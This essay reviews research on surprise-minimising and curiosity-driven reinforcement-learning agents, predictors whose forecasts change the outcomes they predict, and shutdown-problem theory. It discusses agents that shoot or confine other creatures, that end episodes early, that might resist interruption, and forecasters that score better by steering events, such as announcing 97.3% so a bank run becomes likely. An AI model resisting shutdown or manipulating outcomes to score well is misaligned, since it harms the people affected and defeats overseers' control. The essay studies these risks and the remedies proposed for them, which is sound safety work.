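Berseth and colleagues tried the method in settings where things go wrong if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and the stack grows until the game is lost. The agent learned to clear rows, which keeps the board looking much as it did before. In the shooting game Doom, monsters threw fireballs at the agent, and it learned to dodge them. In a "haunted house", a maze with enemies, the agent could reach a room that the enemies could not enter, but only through doors whose positions changed each episode. It learned to go through the unfamiliar doors to reach the quiet room.

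The team also trained a simulated humanoid robot to cope with physical disturbances. When it started out sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself against the ground near the edge. On a treadmill that carried it backwards, it jumped forward to stay on. On a pedestal, it learned to keep its balance while objects flew at it. It received no reward for standing, but falling produces a rapid series of unfamiliar postures, which it was trained to avoid.

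The Tetris and Doom results come from six training runs with different random seeds, and the humanoid results from twelve. The team also trained comparison agents with two methods that reward novelty. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards an agent when it predicts the consequences of its actions badly. Random network distillation (RND) rewards it for reaching states where a trained network still fails to match the output of a fixed random network. Both methods make sense for exploring an empty building, but rewarding novelty in Tetris gives an agent little reason to keep the board tidy. The ICM and RND agents did worse at the games than SMiRL.

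*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Tetris experiment with five seeds. The surprise-minimising agent consistently survived to the 200-step limit and learned faster than an agent trained on the game's own reward. This is plausibly because the game's reward arrives only when the agent loses, while surprise provides feedback at every step.

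The behaviour looks sensible because Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments, where an agent has to act to keep things familiar. In a stable environment, it can do nothing. When Hugessen and colleagues put a surprise minimiser in a maze where nothing moved, it stood still, much like the animal in the dark room. It also scored zero in Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road.

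### Whom does the agent remove?

The introduction to *SMiRL* mentions that the agent learned to shoot enemies in Doom, although the results measure how much damage it took. An appendix reports similar behaviour in two Atari games. In Assault the agent shot ships, and in Carnival it reduced the number of moving objects on the screen. Berseth and colleagues did not test the following analysis of the reward and the games.

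The experiments used two Doom scenarios, Take Cover and Defend the Line. The controls that the designers provided largely explain why the same reward led to dodging in the first and killing in the second. According to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, the official guide to these scenarios, a player in Take Cover can only move left or right, while a player in Defend the Line can only turn and shoot. An agent trained to avoid surprise can therefore dodge fireballs in Take Cover, but in Defend the Line it has to shoot the enemies that launch them.

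The game's designers also decided to count shooting monsters as a success. The guide says that Defend the Line should teach an agent that killing monsters is "GOOD", and the game awards a point for each kill and deducts one when the player dies. SMiRL's reward has no such term. If the monsters were lost children who changed the picture in the same way, the agent would receive the same rewards for shooting them.

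Another scenario, Basic Notifications, makes the distinction through its scoring. Three monsters appear, and a message identifies the one to kill. The player earns 106 points for killing the right monster and loses 44 for killing the wrong one. Someone had to write those numbers into the game, because the monsters' movements would not reveal which of them it was wrong to shoot.

Killing a monster can add more surprise than it removes, because the flash, the dying monster and the altered scene may all be unfamiliar. Suppose a shot adds 12 nats of surprise in total, and the monster's movements add 0.3 nats a step while it lives. Shooting it then reduces total surprise if more than 40 steps remain. With 1,000 steps remaining, shooting anything that adds more than 0.012 nats a step would reduce it. A longer planning horizon therefore makes the agent less tolerant of small disturbances, although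 we might expect it to make the agent more prudent.

SMiRL makes it hard for the agent to get used to its neighbours instead, because its model records how often each state occurs but not the order in which states follow one another. If a guard marches back and forth between two squares, switching at every step, his next position is easy to predict. But each square is filled half the time, so the agent's model assigns him a surprise of 1.39 nats at every step, however long it watches. If he stood still or lay dead, the surprise would fall close to zero after the model had recorded enough steps. The agent is therefore averse to movement itself, even when the movement is perfectly regular.

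### Knowing more and interfering more

An agent that responds only to what it currently sees can ignore other creatures by looking away. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent this in *Information is Power* (2021). Their agent, IC2, keeps a model of things it cannot currently see and tracks how uncertain it is about them. Its reward is higher when its beliefs are both certain and unchanging.

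One experiment compared IC2 with other agents in a simulated world with an empty room and a room containing two moving particles. An agent could stop a particle by "tagging" it. A SMiRL-type agent, which minimised the surprise of its own observations, often stayed in the empty room and left the particles alone. Another agent, rewarded only for information about the particles, found them and watched them without stopping them. IC2 found and stopped both, since a stationary particle stays where the agent last saw it.

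Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cartoon in which an agent loses sight of a goat, goes looking for it and builds a fence round it. The goat would be safer with an agent that didn't know it existed, or with one that was merely curious about it. In this design, knowing that another creature exists gives the agent a reason to confine it. That makes the ethical problem harder, because we usually think it is morally better to take others into account, and this agent does so by treating them as things to keep in place.

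Whether an agent watches or controls its world may also seem to depend on whether it seeks surprise or avoids it. Hugessen and colleagues built an agent, S-Adapt, that chooses between seeking and avoiding surprise using a *bandit*, a simple algorithm that tries several options and gradually favours the one that has scored best. Before each episode, the bandit decides whether the agent will earn reward for familiar or unfamiliar states. After the episode, the bandit is scored on how much the entropy of the states the agent visited differed, in either direction, from the entropy an agent moving at random would produce. A large difference is meant to show that the agent has some control over its world.

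In one test, blue butterflies move around a grid and the game gives a point for each one caught. On a large grid, where a random walker catches few, S-Adapt settled on avoiding surprise and caught more than half of them. On a small grid, where a random walker catches most of them, it settled on seeking surprise and avoided catching them. When Hugessen and colleagues varied the number of butterflies on the large grid, the agent caught nearly all of them when they were very sparse and avoided them when they were crowded. Whether a butterfly survived depended on how many others there were, because that determined which policy would differ most from random movement. The game scores catches as skill, but this would be an arbitrary basis for deciding which butterflies survive.

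The most recent successor removes the switch. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) object that switching changes the reward while the agent is still learning from it. Their agent, PRIME, has a single reward that favours situations it can still learn from and penalises randomness that learning cannot remove. It explores unfamiliar places, and once it has learned what it can, only the penalty remains, so it should prefer calmer outcomes. They tested it on small versions of the butterfly grid and the maze, with 15 seeds for each agent.

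| Agent | What it earns reward for | Butterflies caught per episode | Best rate of reaching the maze exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | Nothing | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | Familiar states | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | States on which several models disagree | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | States its network predicts badly | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | What it can learn, minus irreducible randomness | 3.47 | 0.79 |
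| Trained on the task | Catching butterflies or reaching the exit | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME did well in both environments, but so did RND, a plain novelty method. The experiment therefore gives only modest support for PRIME's more elaborate reward. The maze figures are also the highest values reached during training. By the end of training, PRIME reached the exit only 4% of the time, which Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute to its having nothing more to learn there.

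The butterflies matter more for ethics, because both curiosity and the avoidance of surprise can lead an agent to remove them. PRIME hunted them mainly because a grid with fewer butterflies counted as a new situation, whereas SMiRL gains from catching them because empty squares are predictable. Replacing one motive with the other would protect the butterflies only in some environments, such as Rhinehart's two rooms, where the curious agent gained nothing from tagging.

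### Surprise as one goal among several

Most practical systems would have another goal as well. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, used surprise in this way in a simulated office building. Their controller set hourly energy prices for office workers, who shifted their consumption in response. It earned reward for reducing the energy bill, plus a smaller reward for familiar patterns of consumption:

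total reward = energy reward + α × SMiRL reward

With α at 0.12, the controller reached its best performance after roughly 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the surprise term, and consumption was steadier from day to day. At 0.01, the surprise term made no real difference. At 0.25 or more, the controller performed worse than it did without the term, perhaps because it explored too little.

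But the controller also pushed consumption into sharp peaks just outside the expensive hours. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the electricity grid if many buildings did the same, and say that this exploits a cost the simulation left out. They don't regard it as a defect of the surprise term, since a future reward could favour more even consumption. That is a fair engineering answer, but it means that adding a useful task to surprise minimisation protects only those whose interests the task includes. Neither the reward nor the surprise term accounted for the grid's other customers, and a peak that recurs at the same hour every day is highly predictable, so minimising surprise does little to discourage it.

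### Does the agent have a reason to stay switched on?

If an agent can remove whatever disturbs it, it may treat a person who wants to switch it off as one more disturbance. The usual argument for this worry relies on instrumental convergence rather than surprise. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, serve very different final goals. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if its own survival is not one of its final goals.

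Active inference seems to lead more directly to the same conclusion. An agent chooses plans with low expected free energy, but the framework doesn't specify how far ahead it should look. The natural period might be its whole lifetime, which for a program has no fixed end. Total expected free energy may be infinite over an endless future, but the agent can still improve its prospects by planning further ahead and getting better at carrying out its plans. On this argument, instrumental convergence is the same thing as minimising expected free energy. The argument further supposes that an advanced agent comes to believe it is a free energy minimiser, perhaps by reading the literature, and then values remaining one above anything else its designers gave it to value.

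The further step seems to me a weak inference from the theory itself, because a description can be true of an agent without being one of its goals.

A person who learns that her heart pumps blood does not come to want to pump blood as a result. That belief would become a preference only in an agent designed to take its preferences from its world model.

In an appendix, Berseth and colleagues report that their SMiRL agent learned to end episodes early. If each step adds an average of 1 nat of surprise, a 200-step episode totals 200 nats and a ten-step episode only 10, so the agent can reduce its total surprise by ending the episode sooner. The researchers prevented this with a "god mode", in which the player could not die, and with "soft resets", which restart the game without ending the episode. Losing then became a sudden change within a continuing episode, which the agent had a reason to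 avoid, so its apparent instinct for self-preservation came partly from how the episodes were set up.

Even the choice of units can affect whether an agent does better by surviving. If p(s) is a bell curve, it is a density and can be greater than one, so the reward, which is its logarithm, can be positive. If a temperature varies with a standard deviation of one degree, the average reward is −1.42 a step. If the programmer records the same temperature in tens of degrees, the average is +0.88. An agent that receives nothing after an episode ends would get more reward by finishing early in the first case and by carrying on in the second. An objective that depends on units in this way can hardly contain a general drive to survive.

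The worry is more convincing for an agent that expects to keep running. Suppose it learns its preferences from a daily tally that starts with one day "running" and one day "interrupted", and then runs for 1,000 days without a break. An interruption now has a probability of 1 in 1,002 and a surprise of 6.91 nats, and the surprise rises with each uninterrupted day. If the agent can foresee an interruption, it may treat it as a deviation to prevent, as the first agent in the heated room treats the cold.

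*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes agents that preserve themselves as a means to other goals from agents that treat self-preservation as an end. The agent with the tally is of the second kind. It would resist interruption even after its work was done, because running is itself one of the outcomes it prefers. IC2's objective also suggests resistance to interruption, since it favours a world without change, even predictable change such as a shutdown at five o'clock every Friday.

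However, whether this leads to resistance depends on the agent's preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it itself. Under six assumptions, the agent will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running, and press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown. SMiRL's early endings look like an example of the second case.

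Thorstad also objects to inferring what an agent will do from only one of its goals. Staying in operation may help a robot fetch coffee, but the robot may also care about people's wishes, which could favour letting them switch it off. We cannot infer that it will resist shutdown without knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each one. This is a good objection to the claim that almost any agent would resist, but it is less reassuring about a pure surprise minimiser, which has no concern for people's wishes to weigh against its expectations.

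Such an agent might learn to expect interruptions. If engineers had switched it off on 100 of its 1,000 days, and it had registered the gaps, an interruption would have a surprise of only 2.29 nats. But it might then seek interruptions when they failed to occur, just as the agent in the heated room preferred being warm nine times in ten to always being warm. Thornley wants an agent that neither prevents the button from being pressed nor causes it to be pressed, and routine interruptions would not reliably produce one.

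A better approach may be to make the preference depend on the request. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things but drops them when asked. A designer could give an agent a strong preference for being off when someone has asked it to stop. The agent would then comply, but it might still prefer that nobody asked and try to prevent the request, as a dog can learn to hide what it is eating. It would therefore need a further preference against interfering with the request. Thornley's theorem excludes such a preference by assuming that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

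Two older proposals change what the agent expects. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes agents that act as if shutdown were certain not to happen, and so have no reason to guard against it. This could work for an active inference agent whose target is separate from its expectations, because it would predict no shutdown under any plan. If the agent's expectations are also its preferences, the same change would make shutdown infinitely surprising, so an agent that did predict a shutdown would treat it as the worst possible outcome. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) instead considers an agent that knows its estimate of what is good may be wrong. Such an agent can treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it should stop. A SMiRL agent cannot learn this from the attempt, because its reward is the log probability of its own states and includes nothing that a person could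 correct.

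## Predictors that gain by changing what they predict

The agents in those games could dodge, shoot or tag whatever disturbed them. A system that only answers questions about the future has no such controls, which is partly why some researchers have proposed building AI "oracles" that make forecasts and pursue no goals of their own. But people read forecasts and act on them, so a forecast can change the event it describes. A system scored only on accuracy may therefore score higher by changing the event than by understanding it.

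Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a village school will close next year. Parents who expect it to close send their children elsewhere, and it closes if too many leave. If the forecaster announces 50%, the school closes half the time. If it announces 95%, so many parents leave that the school closes 95% of the time. Both forecasts are honest, since each gives the true chance once people have read it, but their expected surprise differs:

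Announcing 50%: −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats

Announcing 95%: −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20 nats

A forecaster interested only in accuracy has reason to announce 95%, and would have the same reason if the event were the end of a famine or the start of a war. If announcing 5% reassured parents so well that the school closed only 5% of the time, that forecast would also score 0.20. The forecaster would therefore have no reason to prefer the open school to the closed one.

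### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, who writes about AI alignment, illustrates this problem in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, part of his series *Partial Agency* (abramdemski, 2019). The Predict-O-Matic is a machine that answers questions about the future, and its makers want only accuracy from it. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes the passages where things go wrong. In them, stocks will rise or fall because the machine predicts it, and many people will vote based on its forecasts. The main character keeps thinking of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever. Nobody would need to be cruel to bring about that future, because it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

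The story also describes the opposite danger. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and a trader profits by being right when others are wrong. Someone able to flood the streets with jelly beans could first bet that it will happen. If the market gives this a 1% chance, the event has a surprise of 4.61 nats under the market's forecast and almost none under the trader's. A reward for beating other forecasters can therefore encourage disorder, much as a reward for accuracy can encourage oppression.

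*Real-Life Examples* also collects cases from history. In many cultures a person's name changed with age or company, until governments that wanted to tax and conscript people made them adopt permanent surnames. This change made the population easier to predict. By contrast, a forecast from the summer of 2014 may have helped make itself wrong. It projected up to 1.4 million cases of Ebola by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The figure turned out to be far too high, and people later credited the forecast with helping to trigger the international response that averted the worst. Judged only against what happened, it was a terrible forecast, so a system trained for accuracy would have a reason to avoid such warnings.

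It is less clear whether a real predictor would behave like the Predict-O-Matic. John_Maxwell (2019) argues in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor need not think of itself as special. Its model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic, just as it includes staplers, without identifying the Predict-O-Matic as itself. Similarly, people have brains but have to learn neuroscience like any other subject. John_Maxwell also thinks a predictor cannot use its answer as a premise while it is still working that answer out.

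Demski replied with the example of a man who often does whatever the machine predicts. As the machine learns his habits, its forecasts make those habits more regular, which in turn improves the forecasts. The result is a self-fulfilling pattern that neither aimed for. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, added that if training includes cases in which forecasts affected the outcome, it will favour models whose forecasts come true. He agreed that a model trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, would probably not learn this. Self-awareness therefore seems to matter less than whether training ever rewards the predictor for its influence.

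### Incentives that training can uncover

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with several training methods. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their name for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. The change can be welcome, as when a warning system prevents the collisions it predicts. But a news recommender can improve its accuracy in ways its designers did not intend, by changing readers' interests or driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

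They distinguish three stages by which an incentive can lead to behaviour. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner adopts the behaviour. For example, a recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some users are easier to predict than others. The incentive stays hidden if the learner gets no information about how its recommendations affect who comes back. A change to the training method can reveal it, but the learner may still not pursue it, perhaps because it cannot predict which articles would make people leave.

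Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to find out which methods reveal such incentives. These environments are so simple that a learner should have little trouble pursuing any incentive it can detect. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that answers zero for both has an expected squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always answers 0.51 for the second number adds 0.26 to its error on that number but removes its error on the first, so its total is 1.26.

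In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But whatever the agent did in the last round, defecting earns 0.5 more in the current one. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should defect. Cooperating fails the test because a supposedly short-sighted agent is then giving up reward to improve its future situation.

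Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its current error, passed the number test, and its equivalent in reinforcement learning passed the game. Failures became common when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner remained short-sighted, but selection compared learners partly on situations that their earlier choices had created. Large populations and short intervals between replacements produced the most failures.

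Selection over a longer period explains only some of this, because population-based training failed even when the interval was a single step. Another cause is the correlation between an agent's present move and its last one. To isolate it, the researchers used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each move, without any selection between learners. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimated reward for cooperating can then be at least as high as for defecting.

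In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when the researchers gave it an artificial memory of a bad experience with defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without those conditions it always learned to defect, so the result is fragile. The failures with population-based training are more worrying, because a company might adopt such a method just to tune its system faster, without changing what it rewards.

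### Recommenders and their users

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. Users who like the top article become more likely to return. The simulation also increases their interest in its topic, to imitate people's tendency to believe claims they have seen before. The recommender's score depends on how well it predicts clicks.

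With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. In most runs, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. Recommenders trained this way shifted their users more than ordinary ones did above 60% accuracy but less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive.

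Krueger and colleagues built the shift into their simulation, which they call an extremely crude representation of reality. The simulation shows that a training method can speed up a shift, but not how large such shifts are on real platforms. The field studies they cite, from 2014 and 2015, give mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues found that one recommender offered a narrower range of options over time. Facebook's researchers found that its news feed reduced the variety of posts people saw almost as much as their choice of friends did. But Flaxman and Goel, who studied 50,000 internet users in the United States, found that social media and search engines were associated with both more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users.

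None of these findings measures predictability. A narrower list of recommendations doesn't show that users are more predictable, because they might click on it as erratically as before. A better test would use one fixed model to forecast the choices of people randomly assigned to use a recommender or go without one. If both groups were equally easy to forecast, that would count against the worry. If the recommender's users were easier to forecast, researchers would still have to find out whether it had changed their interests or whether its less predictable users had simply left.

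A company would not have to intend any of this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists economic competition and population-based training among the pressures that could favour predictors that influence what they predict. If platforms with predictable users sell more advertising, such platforms may spread even though their engineers train the models only to predict clicks.

### Honest forecasts rarely score best

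In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for the general problem of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. They distinguished two properties that a designer might want. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error after each model's effect on the outcomes is taken into account. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this one has brought about.

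*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) applies these ideas to probability forecasts. If p is the announced chance of an event and f(p) is its real chance after the announcement, a forecast is honest when f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster that cannot influence the event expects to do best by reporting its real belief. The logarithmic score, which is minus the surprise, is one example.

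With influence, that guarantee fails. For an event that either happens or does not, the expected logarithmic score is f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p). At an honest forecast, its slope is:

f′(p) × ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here f′(p) measures how strongly the event responds to a small change in the forecast. A slight departure from an honest forecast loses almost no accuracy, but it can push the event towards certainty, which improves the score. The slope is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the honest answer is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth scoring rules and under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

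They illustrate the setting with a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money on the basis of the forecast, according to this formula:

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows their logarithmic scores and those of the best dishonest forecast at each end.

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Expected surprise (nats) |
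|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.25 |

A newspaper scored on accuracy would be indifferent between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails, if it had to be honest. If it could publish whatever scored best, it would announce a 97.3% chance of failure, and the bank would almost certainly fail. This is because the bank's customers happen to respond in a way that makes failure slightly easier to predict, not because the score favours failure itself. A different formula for their response could have favoured survival.

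Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, with randomly chosen effects on the world. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities, measured as straight-line distance. These were toy models that scored forecasts with a squared-error rule, but the results suggest that the problem isn't limited to contrived cases.

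Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once people act on it. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecast is 90%, the unit gives extra care and the chance falls to 20%, but if the forecast is 20%, the unit withholds it and the chance is 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care. Its expected surprise is 0.44 nats, and nine in ten of these patients die because they don't get the extra care.

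### When people fit themselves to a prediction

In all these cases people respond to what a forecast contains. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people also respond to a prediction they have not seen. Their experiments adapt Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds a dollar, and Box B holds either three dollars or nothing. A participant can take both boxes or only Box B. Before choosing, the participant learns that an AI has already predicted the choice, and that Box B holds the three dollars only if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B. Since the contents are fixed, taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking only Box B.

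Across four studies with 1,305 participants, many people gave up the dollar in Box A, although taking it would have increased their payment whether Box B was full or empty. In the first study, of 200 people, 41% took only Box B when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, of 601 people, 42% of those who had chatted with the AI beforehand took only Box B, as did 45% of those who had not and 15.3% of those facing a random process. In the two studies combined, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random process (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

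The AI did not predict anything, because Naito and Shirado had fixed its answers in advance. It could influence participants only through what they believed about it, and those beliefs only partly explain their choices. People in the AI groups thought it would predict them correctly about 62% of the time, and those who took one box gave similar figures to those who took both. Even a person who treats her own choice as evidence of what is in the box should take Box B alone only if she thinks the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time, and the average participant's confidence was lower than that.

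This kind of evidence also misled the Q-learning agent, which assigned a high value to cooperating because cooperation usually went with a favourable past. The agent had learned that association from its own rewards, whereas the participants had no record of the AI's accuracy.

Predictions by human experts had a larger effect than predictions by AI. In the third study, 303 participants read three stories about a job interview, a mobile phone plan and freelance work. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice 10.6% of the time with no predictor, 26.7% with an AI and 36.6% with human experts. The odds of making that choice were 1.67 times higher with human experts than with AI. Participants were not playing for money in these stories, but the result makes it hard to attribute the effect to something peculiar to AI.

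In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people in the second group increasingly took both boxes. An observer who saw only the accuracy figures could easily conclude that the AI was improving. Naito and Shirado call the effect a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning may explain much of it, since Box B was always empty for the second group and anyone who took it alone got nothing. Still, 30.6% of that group took only Box B in the last round, twice the share in the earlier study's random condition.

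### What the remedies leave open

One proposal is to make a predictor short-sighted, so that it ignores the later effects of its answers. Demski's essay *Partial Agency* mentions two names for this, "myopia" and "stop-gradients". Krueger and colleagues tried to preserve short-sightedness by *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of an environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve one copy has moved to another by the time the benefit arrives, so a different learner receives it. Context swapping brought failures close to the baseline in both unit tests, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and a one-step interval.

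In the news simulation, context swapping did not significantly reduce the shift in users under population-based training, and it hampered learning when that training was not used. The copies had developed different audiences, so what a learner found out in one was less useful in the next. Even with better engineering, a predictor that ignores future questions may still gain by influencing the outcome it is currently predicting, as the newspaper does when it announces 97.3%.

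To close this gap, a designer can have the predictor treat the event's chance as fixed while it chooses a forecast, then retrain it on what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such procedures lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. The predictor no longer picks whichever honest forecast scores best, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts. If the newspaper starts by announcing 50%, the real chance of a run is 47.6%, and repeated retraining lowers the forecast to 10%. If it starts at 65%, retraining raises the forecast to 90%. The bank's chance of survival therefore depends on a starting forecast that somebody may have chosen without much thought.

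A designer could also have an oracle predict a world that its answer cannot affect, by sealing a random share of its forecasts and scoring only those. Influencing the world through its forecasts would then never improve its score. Naito and Shirado's participants did respond to a sealed prediction, but only to the fact that it existed, which a predictor cannot exploit by changing its answer.

The resulting forecast predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Doctors in intensive care need to know this, and the Ebola projection was roughly this kind of forecast. It is less useful to a bank's customers, because the chance of a run changes as soon as they read it. Sealing forecasts can also harm patients. If the hospital sealed 5% of its forecasts for 1,000 of the patients in Hudson's example, and those 50 went without extra care, about 45 of them would die instead of 10.

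A more direct solution is to change the scoring rule, and Oesterheld and colleagues work out the exact limits of this approach. For two outcomes, they can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as they like, if they know how strongly forecasts affect the event. But the penalty for a given error then varies enormously, so an expert might lose millions of dollars for a misjudgement near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for the same misjudgement near one half. If there are several honest forecasts, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest of them. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

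Hudson avoids some of these limits by asking for conditional forecasts and making predictors compete. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments, one that cures half of patients and one that cures a quarter. If a single predictor reports these rates honestly, she chooses the better treatment, and the predictor's expected surprise is 0.69 nats. If it claims that the better treatment cures only 20%, she chooses the worse one, and the predictor's expected surprise falls to 0.56 nats, which improves its score but makes her patients less likely to be cured.

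Hudson's rule gives each of two predictors its own score minus the other's. When both report honestly, each has an expected score of zero whichever treatment the doctor picks, so neither gains by steering her. In one version, she takes the more favourable forecast for each treatment and chooses the treatment that looks best. If one predictor underrates the better treatment and the other is honest, she still chooses correctly, and the dishonest one has an expected loss of 0.22 nats. If both underrate it, either one can gain 0.22 nats by reporting honestly. In a toy environment, training on this objective made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned.

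The main proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, which no real one does. The method also covers only influence that passes through a decision maker who chooses among known actions. A newspaper forecast reaches thousands of readers who each decide for themselves, and it can frighten them before anyone has chosen anything. Even where the method works, a lender who asked which terms would most reliably ruin a borrower would get answers as honest as the doctor's.

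## Groups that stay predictable through conformity and exclusion

People also adjust to predictions that nobody publishes. Most of us can guess what others in a queue, a lecture hall or a family expect of us, and we usually do it. Some psychologists and active inference researchers think that social norms are largely shared expectations of this kind, and that people follow them partly because breaking them makes everyone nearby harder to predict. If so, an agent that lives among other people and minimises surprise has a reason to behave decently wherever the local norms are decent.

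### Why do what others expect?

People may conform because they think others know better or because they want to be liked. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, try to explain why people also conform when they have nothing to gain, as when someone suppresses a cough in a quiet hallway or waits until the end of a lecture to go to the toilet. They call the obligation people feel in such cases a "sense of should". They distinguish it from moral obligation, which they say comes from a personal value and may require defying others' expectations, for example by telling a painful truth.

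Their explanation starts with the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of an adult's total at rest. Much of that energy goes to signalling between neurons. According to predictive theories of the brain, neurons save energy by transmitting only the part of a signal that the brain failed to predict. On this view, an unpredictable environment takes more energy to process, and much of the human environment is other people.

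Suppose Amelia and Bob share an office kitchen, and Bob expects her to leave his lunch alone. If she eats it, his prediction error gives him information, so he may change his model of her, and then his behaviour. He might hide his food, complain to the manager or eat hers. Unless Amelia can foresee which, his new behaviour produces prediction errors for her. Theriault and colleagues condense these steps into one relation:

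Amelia's prediction error from Bob ∝ | b − p |

Here b is what Amelia does, p is what Bob predicts she will do, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If she leaves the lunch alone, she can expect Bob to carry on as before. The relation holds even if nobody punishes her, since Bob only has to react. After enough such experiences, she feels uneasy before she breaks an expectation, and this unease is the sense of should.

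To act on the relation, Amelia has to know what Bob expects, but she cannot see his predictions. She can guess from what he expected in the past, or from what most people expect in a shared kitchen. She can test her guess by acting on it and watching whether he becomes harder or easier to predict. Theriault and colleagues therefore think that people learn norms partly by breaking them.

### The red light at four in the morning

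This mechanism works through Bob's reactions, so it should weaken when he cannot react. Yet some people stop at a red light at four in the morning with nobody around. Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, explain this with *deontic cues*, features of the environment that indicate an obligatory social rule. Such a cue directly influences which plan the agent chooses, so the agent doesn't need to work out what other people are thinking.

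In active inference, an agent normally favours plans with low expected free energy G. Constant and colleagues treat that preference as a prior probability P(π) for each plan π, and then update it on the cue o as Bayes' rule requires:

ln P(π|o) = ln P(o|π) + ln P(π) + a constant

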